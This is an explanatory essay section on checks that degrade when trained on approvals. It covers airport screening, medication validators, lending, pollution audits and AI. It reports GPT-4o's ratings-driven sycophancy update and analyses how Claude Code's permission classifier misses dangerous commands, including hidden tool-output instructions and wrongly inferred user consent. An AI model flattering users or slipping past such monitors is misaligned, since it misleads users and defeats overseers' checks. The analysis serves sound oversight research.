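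### Seeds that are too easy or too obvious

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake. This gives screeners practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see. European Union rules also set a minimum hit rate at many airports, and screeners who fall below it have to retrain and pass a test.

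The images are not always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of them. About 34% either contained a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were more common when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

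Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Even if they had caught every unrealistic image because it looked fake, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. Undercover tests have produced much worse results. In 2017, US inspectors tried to get prohibited items through airport checkpoints, and the screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time, according to an unnamed source cited in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The two results come from different countries, and an undercover test covers the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray screen. Still, they show that it would be risky to treat a high score on projected images as the catch rate for well-hidden weapons.

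Undercover tests can also become too obvious. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), compared two groups who ran the same tests for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. One group worked at the airports they tested, and the other came from headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, screeners consistently did better when local staff ran the test. The auditors saw one likely reason: the local official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint. At another airport, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The tests also varied in difficulty because about 80 local teams built their own test bags.

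According to GAO's 2016 *Aviation Security*, TSA had already found such a problem in an older testing programme, whose pass rates probably overstated screeners' true performance. By the time of the later report, one TSA office had tightened its methods. Its testers told the airport's security director only just before they started, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round. They also discarded results from screeners who had faced the same item before.

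A hospital could borrow most of these precautions. Its fictitious patients need ordinary names and believable histories, and their orders should arrive at ordinary times. Errors that were wrongly approved in the past make good models for new seeds because they have already passed a check. The hospital also has to keep seeds out of the training data. Otherwise the next validator could learn to recognise them and score 100% while missing as many real errors as before.

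### How often people miss rare errors

Seeds can also mislead if testers insert too many, because people are better at finding things they see often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with volunteers in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

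Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the daily work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the insertions. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers their practice had missed.

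The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. Whatever the explanation, a hospital that tests its pharmacists in a classroom with a stack of mostly dangerous orders will probably overestimate how many they catch on the job. Inserting about 20 seeds a month for five months would be better. With 200 harmful orders already among the month's 10,000, the pharmacists would hardly notice the extra 20.

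These experiments also suggest why reviewers find so few of the errors that a validator misses. In the example at the start of this section, only about 0.6% of the unflagged orders are harmful. The frequency of each kind of error also matters. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A pharmacist could be good at finding overdoses and still miss most cases of one rare drug combination.

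Telling people to slow down is unlikely to fix this. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was a burst of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. One recent explanation for the misses is inattention, based on an experiment with 60 people that Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) report in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

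Seeding errors to test checkers can also improve their performance, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, and scattered extra Ts through the task with feedback after each one. The students then found more of the rare real Ts without raising more false alarms. But when they had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers had inserted more often. A hospital that seeds many kidney overdoses may therefore make its pharmacists better at finding those, and then wrongly conclude that they are just as good at finding other errors.

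### Random audits of approved orders

In a random audit, a specialist rereads a sample of the orders the validator approved. Unlike seeding, this can uncover kinds of error that nobody expected. But most approved orders are fine, so an audit finds few errors. If 0.6% of approved orders are harmful, rereading 500 will turn up about three on average, with a 5% chance of turning up none.

If an audit of 500 approved orders finds three harmful ones, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. The original validator approves 9,370 orders each month, so between 12 and about 160 of those could be harmful, and the catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 92%. If the catch rate fell to 35%, an audit of 500 orders would find about seven harmful ones, and chance alone could easily explain the difference between three and seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a fall this large,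 the hospital would need to audit more than 3,000 orders in each period. At five minutes an order, a specialist would need over 250 hours for each of the two periods.

The hospital can save work by auditing more orders from the riskiest groups. Suppose 9% of the orders the validator passes for patients with recent kidney trouble are harmful. A hundred audits of those orders would find about nine harmful ones, compared with about one if the audits were spread over all approved orders. The hospital must then weight the results, as in the correction for unverified cases described earlier.

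Auditors also miss errors, and their verdicts can depend on what they already know. Evans and colleagues report that when doctors reread old mammograms of women who later developed cancer, the share they judge to be missed cancers ranges from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether they know about the later cancer. A specialist who knows that a patient bled may likewise find fault with an order that looked reasonable at the time. The hospital should mix such orders with ones that no complication followed, and hide the outcomes until the specialist has given her verdict.

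### A second review without the verdict

A blind second review shows how much the reviewers rely on the validator. The hospital randomly assigns pharmacists to two groups, gives both groups the same kinds of orders, and hides the validator's verdict from one group. If the pharmacists who can't see the verdict reject many more of the harmful orders that the validator passed, the others have been deferring to the validator.

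With real orders, this test needs as many cases as an audit because harmful orders are so rare. With seeded errors, it needs far fewer. Suppose the hospital takes 100 seeded errors that the validator has passed and sends 50 to each group. If the pharmacists who see the approval stop five, and those who don't see it stop 30, their catch rates are 10% and 60%. Even with groups this small, the confidence intervals are far apart, at roughly 3% to 22% and 45% to 74%.

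Hiding the verdict doesn't remove habits that the two groups share, such as accepting the same dangerous drug combination. A reviewer from another hospital or specialty, or a different kind of system, may notice the danger. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covered 95 cancers. As first reader, the AI missed eight, seven of them masses. The human first readers missed 15 between them, and only seven of those were masses. These numbers are small, and the study compared the combined misses of several people with those of one AI, but the results suggest that the AI and the human readers had trouble with different cancers.

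A second review also takes as much work as the first, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether a second searcher reduces the problem of rare errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested seeding breast screening with known cases instead and found it no more sensitive than having two people read each image. Hospitals that already review every order twice therefore have no clear reason to replace the second reviewer with seeds, but they still need seeds to measure how well both reviewers are doing.

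### Repairing a captured validator

The order of the repairs matters, because new labels do little good if the hospital keeps mixing them with bad ones.

1. **Stop retraining on approvals.** This costs almost nothing at first. The hospital can return to an earlier version if that version does better on the tests. The cost grows over time, since a frozen validator knows nothing about new drugs, so pharmacists may have to write rules for those by hand.

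2. **Relabel past approvals.** One way is to start from patients who came to harm and work back to their orders. Dutch researchers did this with breast screening in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*. They went back to the last mammogram of women whose cancer appeared between screenings, and judged that 345 of 1,446 cancers, or 24%, had been missed. If a quarter of a hospital's investigations revealed a bad order and each took half an hour, every corrected label would cost two hours of work. This approach finds only the harm that came to light, so the hospital also needs a random sample. Once the catch rate has fallen to 35%, rereading 2,000 approved orders at five minutes each would find about 27 harmful ones, at a cost of roughly six hours per label. Orders that a pharmacist stopped in time must keep their label as harmful, even though the patient was fine.

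3. **Keep a test set that the process cannot write to.** It should contain orders with outcome labels, and someone outside the team that trains the validator should control it. The main cost is that the hospital can't use these hard-won labels for training. It also has to limit how often developers see the scores. If they try 20 versions that each catch 70% of errors, but not the same ones, the best of them will score nearly 79% on a test with 100 harmful orders through luck alone.

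4. **Hide the verdict from some reviewers.** For a random tenth of orders, the pharmacist could record her decision before the validator's verdict appears, and then change it if the verdict points out something she missed. Her first decision becomes a label that the validator did not influence, and the patient still gets the benefit of both checks. If careful review takes two extra minutes, 1,000 orders a month will cost 33 hours. They will include only about 20 harmful orders, and she will miss some of those.

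5. **Retrain and test again.** The hospital should compare the new validator with the old one at the same false alarm rate, separately for each important kind of error, and use fresh seeds in case the old ones have leaked. Another 100 seeds will confirm a large improvement but not a small one. After that, testing becomes a permanent expense.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. Between 2015 and September 2018, one of TSA's testing offices submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. GAO found that none had been formally resolved through that process, and that officials had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office should begin the work.

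### When to retire the validator instead

Repair isn't always worthwhile. In the example at the start of this section, the captured validator and the pharmacist together stop 66 of the 200 harmful orders, or 33%. If pharmacists working alone would catch a larger share, patients would be safer without the validator. The hospital can estimate that share from the blind review, and if it is anywhere near 60%, the validator is doing more harm than good.

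Switching the validator off helps only if the pharmacists then have time to examine every order. If they carried on as before and caught 2% of the 200 harmful orders themselves, the other 196 would reach the wards. A cautious hospital could first switch the validator off on a few wards, add staff there, and use seeds to compare those wards with the rest.

Retirement makes the most sense for small hospitals. A hospital that handles 1,000 orders a month has about 20 harmful ones, so it might need years to collect enough outcome labels to retrain a validator properly. It could drop the part that learns and keep the fixed rules, which it can test with imaginary patients in an afternoon. A large hospital group has more reason to pay for repair, since it can pool labels from many sites and spread the cost over far more orders.

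## Where the same failure appears outside medicine

How easily an organisation can get outcome labels depends on its field. A hospital may never connect a patient's bleeding with the order that caused it, whereas a bank can see from its own accounts which borrowers have stopped paying. For a check that learns from each field's everyday records, the table shows who supplies the labels, which decisions outcomes later test, and what the check shares with the thing it checks. These details help in judging how likely capture is in a field. The entries in the last column are predictions and have not been measured.

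| Field | Who supplies the labels | Decisions that outcomes later test | What the check shares with what it checks | Expected capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | Pharmacists | A few approvals, no rejections | Chart data and the pharmacists' habits | Strong |
| Software review | Programmers who approve changes | Approved changes that visibly fail | The code, and sometimes the model that wrote it | Weak for visible faults, strong for hidden ones |
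| Lending | Borrowers, by repaying or not | Nearly all approved loans, no refused ones | The application form | Weak for bad loans, but wrongful refusals persist |
| Chatbot training | Users who rate answers | Very few | The same ratings | Strong |
| Agent permissions | Users who click "approve" | Actions whose damage someone notices | The user's instructions, and often the model family | Strong if it learns from clicks, absent if it follows written rules |
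| Pollution audits | Auditors whom the plants pay | Only readings that someone repeats | An interest in a favourable report | Strong |

### Software review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. Merging a change approves it, so a company that trained an AI reviewer on its past merges would be training it on an approval record.

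He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read on average.

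The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of all pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from roughly 44% to 31%, so silent approvals now make up more of the human reviews. With a silent approval, as with the pharmacist's four approvals, the reviewer may have read every line or none.

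The company's quality measures barely moved. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability. Developers also have to notice a fault before they undo the change that caused it, and they may notice fewer faults if they read less code.

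These conditions favour capture, but the study did not examine how the AI reviewers learned, so it cannot show that capture occurred. Some evidence also suggests that people did not approve AI code without checking it. After the target took effect, AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other requests of similar size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

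Software has one advantage over medicine, which is that when a program crashes, developers can often trace the fault to a particular change and correct that change's label. This helps less with faults that rarely come to light. In the simple model of retraining described earlier, reviewers upheld 90% of correct flags and found 2% of missed errors, and the validator's catch rate tended toward 17%. If later failures reveal a random half of the faults of some kind, and someone corrects their labels, the catch rate for those faults tends toward 91%. For security holes that come to light only one time in a hundred, it tends toward 23%. The same AI reviewer could therefore catch most faults that crash a program while missing most security holes.

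The reviewer may also share the author's misunderstandings if the same family of models writes and reviews the code. In the repeated missile experiment, agents from different companies misread the same launch conditions, and a reviewer that misread them too would have approved the code. Running the program on cases with known answers gives the reviewer information it cannot get from reading the code.

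### Lending

A lender's scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses the applicants who look riskiest. As with bail, the lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves. It therefore learns about its false approvals but not its false alarms, whereas the pharmacy has the opposite blind spot.

Suppose a lender refuses all 500 applicants who recently changed jobs, because a few such borrowers once defaulted. If 400 of the 500 would have repaid, the rule is a costly mistake. But the lender's new data contain no recent job-changers, so no amount of retraining on them can correct the rule.

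Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used an unusual sample to measure what such data leave out. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way.

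Refusals cannot explain the whole gap. The rest of the data contain 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones. Even if every refused applicant would have defaulted, only 58% of the two groups combined would count as bad. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps because it came from a different period.

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as a set of techniques for labeling rejected cases. The crudest version labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. This trains the model on the lender's own refusals, and the 400 job-changers who would have repaid become false examples of bad borrowers.

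In another version, called hard cutoff augmentation, a model trained on accepted applicants scores the refused ones, and the lender labels those above a chosen risk as bad. These labels then become training data, so the model's errors can spread. In parcelling, the lender groups refused applicants by score and assumes they are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score. If 10% of accepted applicants in a group default, the lender might assume that 15% of the refused ones would have. This works only if the lender estimates the difference well.

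Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious method, which labels only a selection of refused applicants and trains the labelling model separately from the scoring model. In a simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to missing labels. They conclude that reject inference is difficult and has only modest potential.

Correcting how the model was tested helped more than correcting how it was trained. In the simulation, testing only on accepted applicants predicted that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. The corrected test also includes refused applicants. It draws possible outcomes for them many times, using an earlier estimate of each applicant's risk, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method depends on those earlier risk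 estimates, but in the simulation it was more accurate than testing on accepted applicants alone even when the estimates were poor.

In the simulation, the pharmacy's validator got worse with each round of retraining, but the lender's model gradually improved. Outcome labels made the difference, because every round added accepted applicants whose actual repayment the lender had seen. The lender's model never matched one that also had data on whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

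A lender can get the missing labels by approving some applicants at random. At the rates in Monedo's data, about 1,300 of 1,967 randomly approved loans would go bad, about 530 more than among the same number of ordinary loans. That is expensive, but a lender can choose to accept the losses, whereas a hospital cannot let dangerous orders through to collect labels.

### Chatbot training

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, and users' ratings can supply one of the reward signals that score the model's answers.

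In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing "too much on short-term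 feedback".

Ratings could have this effect because people give them before they have lived with the consequences of the advice. Suppose a man asks whether he should resign tonight without another job. One answer praises his courage, and another asks how he will pay the rent. He may well prefer the first. The developers get his rating within seconds but probably never learn whether the advice was good.

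The update also passed the checks meant to stop a bad release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide releases measured sycophancy. The company then tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked, so a test of whether users liked it would miss the same flaws as the training.

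Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off. They had talked to it and judged it partly against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, so their check relied on a different standard. But none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

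This case is closer to over-optimisation than to validator capture, because training on the ratings had changed the generator. The release checks had not learned from approvals or lost any ability, so they were not captured in the strict sense. But a release check trained to predict which updates users would like would probably have passed this update too.

User feedback still had some value. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring that included such feedback. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases when experts raise serious concerns, even if user results look good. A sycophancy test based on the written principles can penalise an answer that users liked.

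### Agent permissions

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic that can run commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They were clearly able to say no, though they may have rejected many of the plans over taste rather than safety.

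Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the 97% does not show how many dangerous ones people let through. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

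These figures give a rough idea of what training on users' clicks would do. A validator that copied the testers perfectly would catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The testers' clicks also became less informative during a session, as they went from refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people.

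Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that follows written instructions rather than a standard based on clicks. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data or switching off security logs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

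When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse, but Ghafouri's clinical judges did much better when they could see the health record's responses. This may be because facts about the system help a judge, while the agent's account of its own actions distracts it. Anthropic removed both kinds of text together, so its test can't separate their effects, but a later result is consistent with this explanation. After Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the setting, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of attacks it missed in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

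The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length about anything the first flags and can let it through. The table shows the results of Anthropic's earlier tests.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | Misses among 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
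| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic had also used these cases to choose what the classifier should see and to tune its first stage, so the classifier might miss a larger share of new cases. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, as an approval record would.

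In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the user might have approved one similar action earlier. Approvals can therefore mislead a check that has never trained on them, if it treats them as evidence about the current case.

Users had also been loosening the older permission system. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automatic mode ignores the broadest ones because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

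### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An audit can fail even if the auditor knows how to find the problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence if they filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

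*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

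Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system. The table shows the results at those plants for particles in boiler smoke.

| Reading, compared with the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

If the repeated measurements were right, the auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 plants that broke the limit, or about 12%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

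The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and may have run more cleanly that day, but this was true under both systems, so it cannot explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

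This result also shows where the comparison with learned checks fails. The auditors could measure pollution all along, and they reported it more honestly once they had a reason to. A validator that has learned to approve overdoses can't already identify them, so its developers have to train it on better labels rather than change its incentives.

Money can lead to validator capture indirectly. Suppose the regulator had trained a model on the old audit reports to predict which plants were breaking the law. The model would have learned that hardly any were, repeating the errors of people who had a financial interest in the answer even though it had none itself.

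The repeated measurements carry over better than the pay reform. They do the same job as a random audit of approved orders, and they test the smoke itself rather than review the auditor's report again. The experiment cannot show how much the measurements achieved alone, because the researchers introduced them together with random assignment and higher pay. Duflo and colleagues suspect that each part needed the others. For instance, if a plant could still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

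### Independent validation in banks

American bank regulators have long asked banks to have their statistical models checked independently. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a new version, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). "Validation" here means periodically evaluating a whole model, such as one that scores loan applicants, rather than checking each of its outputs.

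The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. OpenAI's testers had relevant expertise, but their doubts did not stop the release. Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms but depended on the plants for their income. The guidance adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

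Two other recommendations in the guidance deal more directly with capture. One is to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which means using outcome labels. The other is for banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, since these may fail together. A bank that buys a model from another company should learn what it can about the model's design and the data behind it.

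The guidance does not mention refused loan applicants, so a bank could follow its advice on outcomes and still test its scoring model only on people it had accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues found that testing this way can make a model look far better than it is.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents because these technologies are new and changing quickly, and they tell banks to work out suitable controls for themselves. A bank that used a language model to check another language model's work could apply the guidance's principles, but the guidance would not cover either model.

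### Where capture should be weak or absent

Capture depends on using approvals in place of outcomes as training labels, so it should be weak wherever reliable outcomes reach the training data soon enough. In the simple model of retraining, with the same reviewers as in the software example, a validator that starts with a catch rate of 70% stays there if outcomes correct the labels of a random 18% of harmful cases. If outcomes correct more, the validator improves, even though its reviewers are nearly useless.

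A lender that makes one-month loans should easily pass that mark, since it soon learns about nearly every bad loan it approved. So should a company whose programs must produce answers it can verify exactly. If it tests every program against known answers, it doesn't need to use a reviewer's approval as a label.

Feedback has to be accurate as well as fast. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds but shows only that the user liked the answer. Test results are quick too, but if an AI system misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same mistake. The corrections also have to cover every kind of error. A software company could correct far more than 18% of its labels and still have almost no corrected labels for security holes.

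Training cannot capture a check that never learns, such as an infusion pump's hard limit. Claude Code's automatic mode likewise has some actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. People can still capture such a check by loosening its settings, as with the overridden drug warnings.

Anthropic could likewise capture its classifier by rewriting the instructions until the classifier allowed whatever users had approved. Seeded commands and Apollo Research's attacks offer some protection against this, because their labels don't depend on what users approved. Anthropic never had access to one set of those attacks, so it couldn't tune the classifier to catch them. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.
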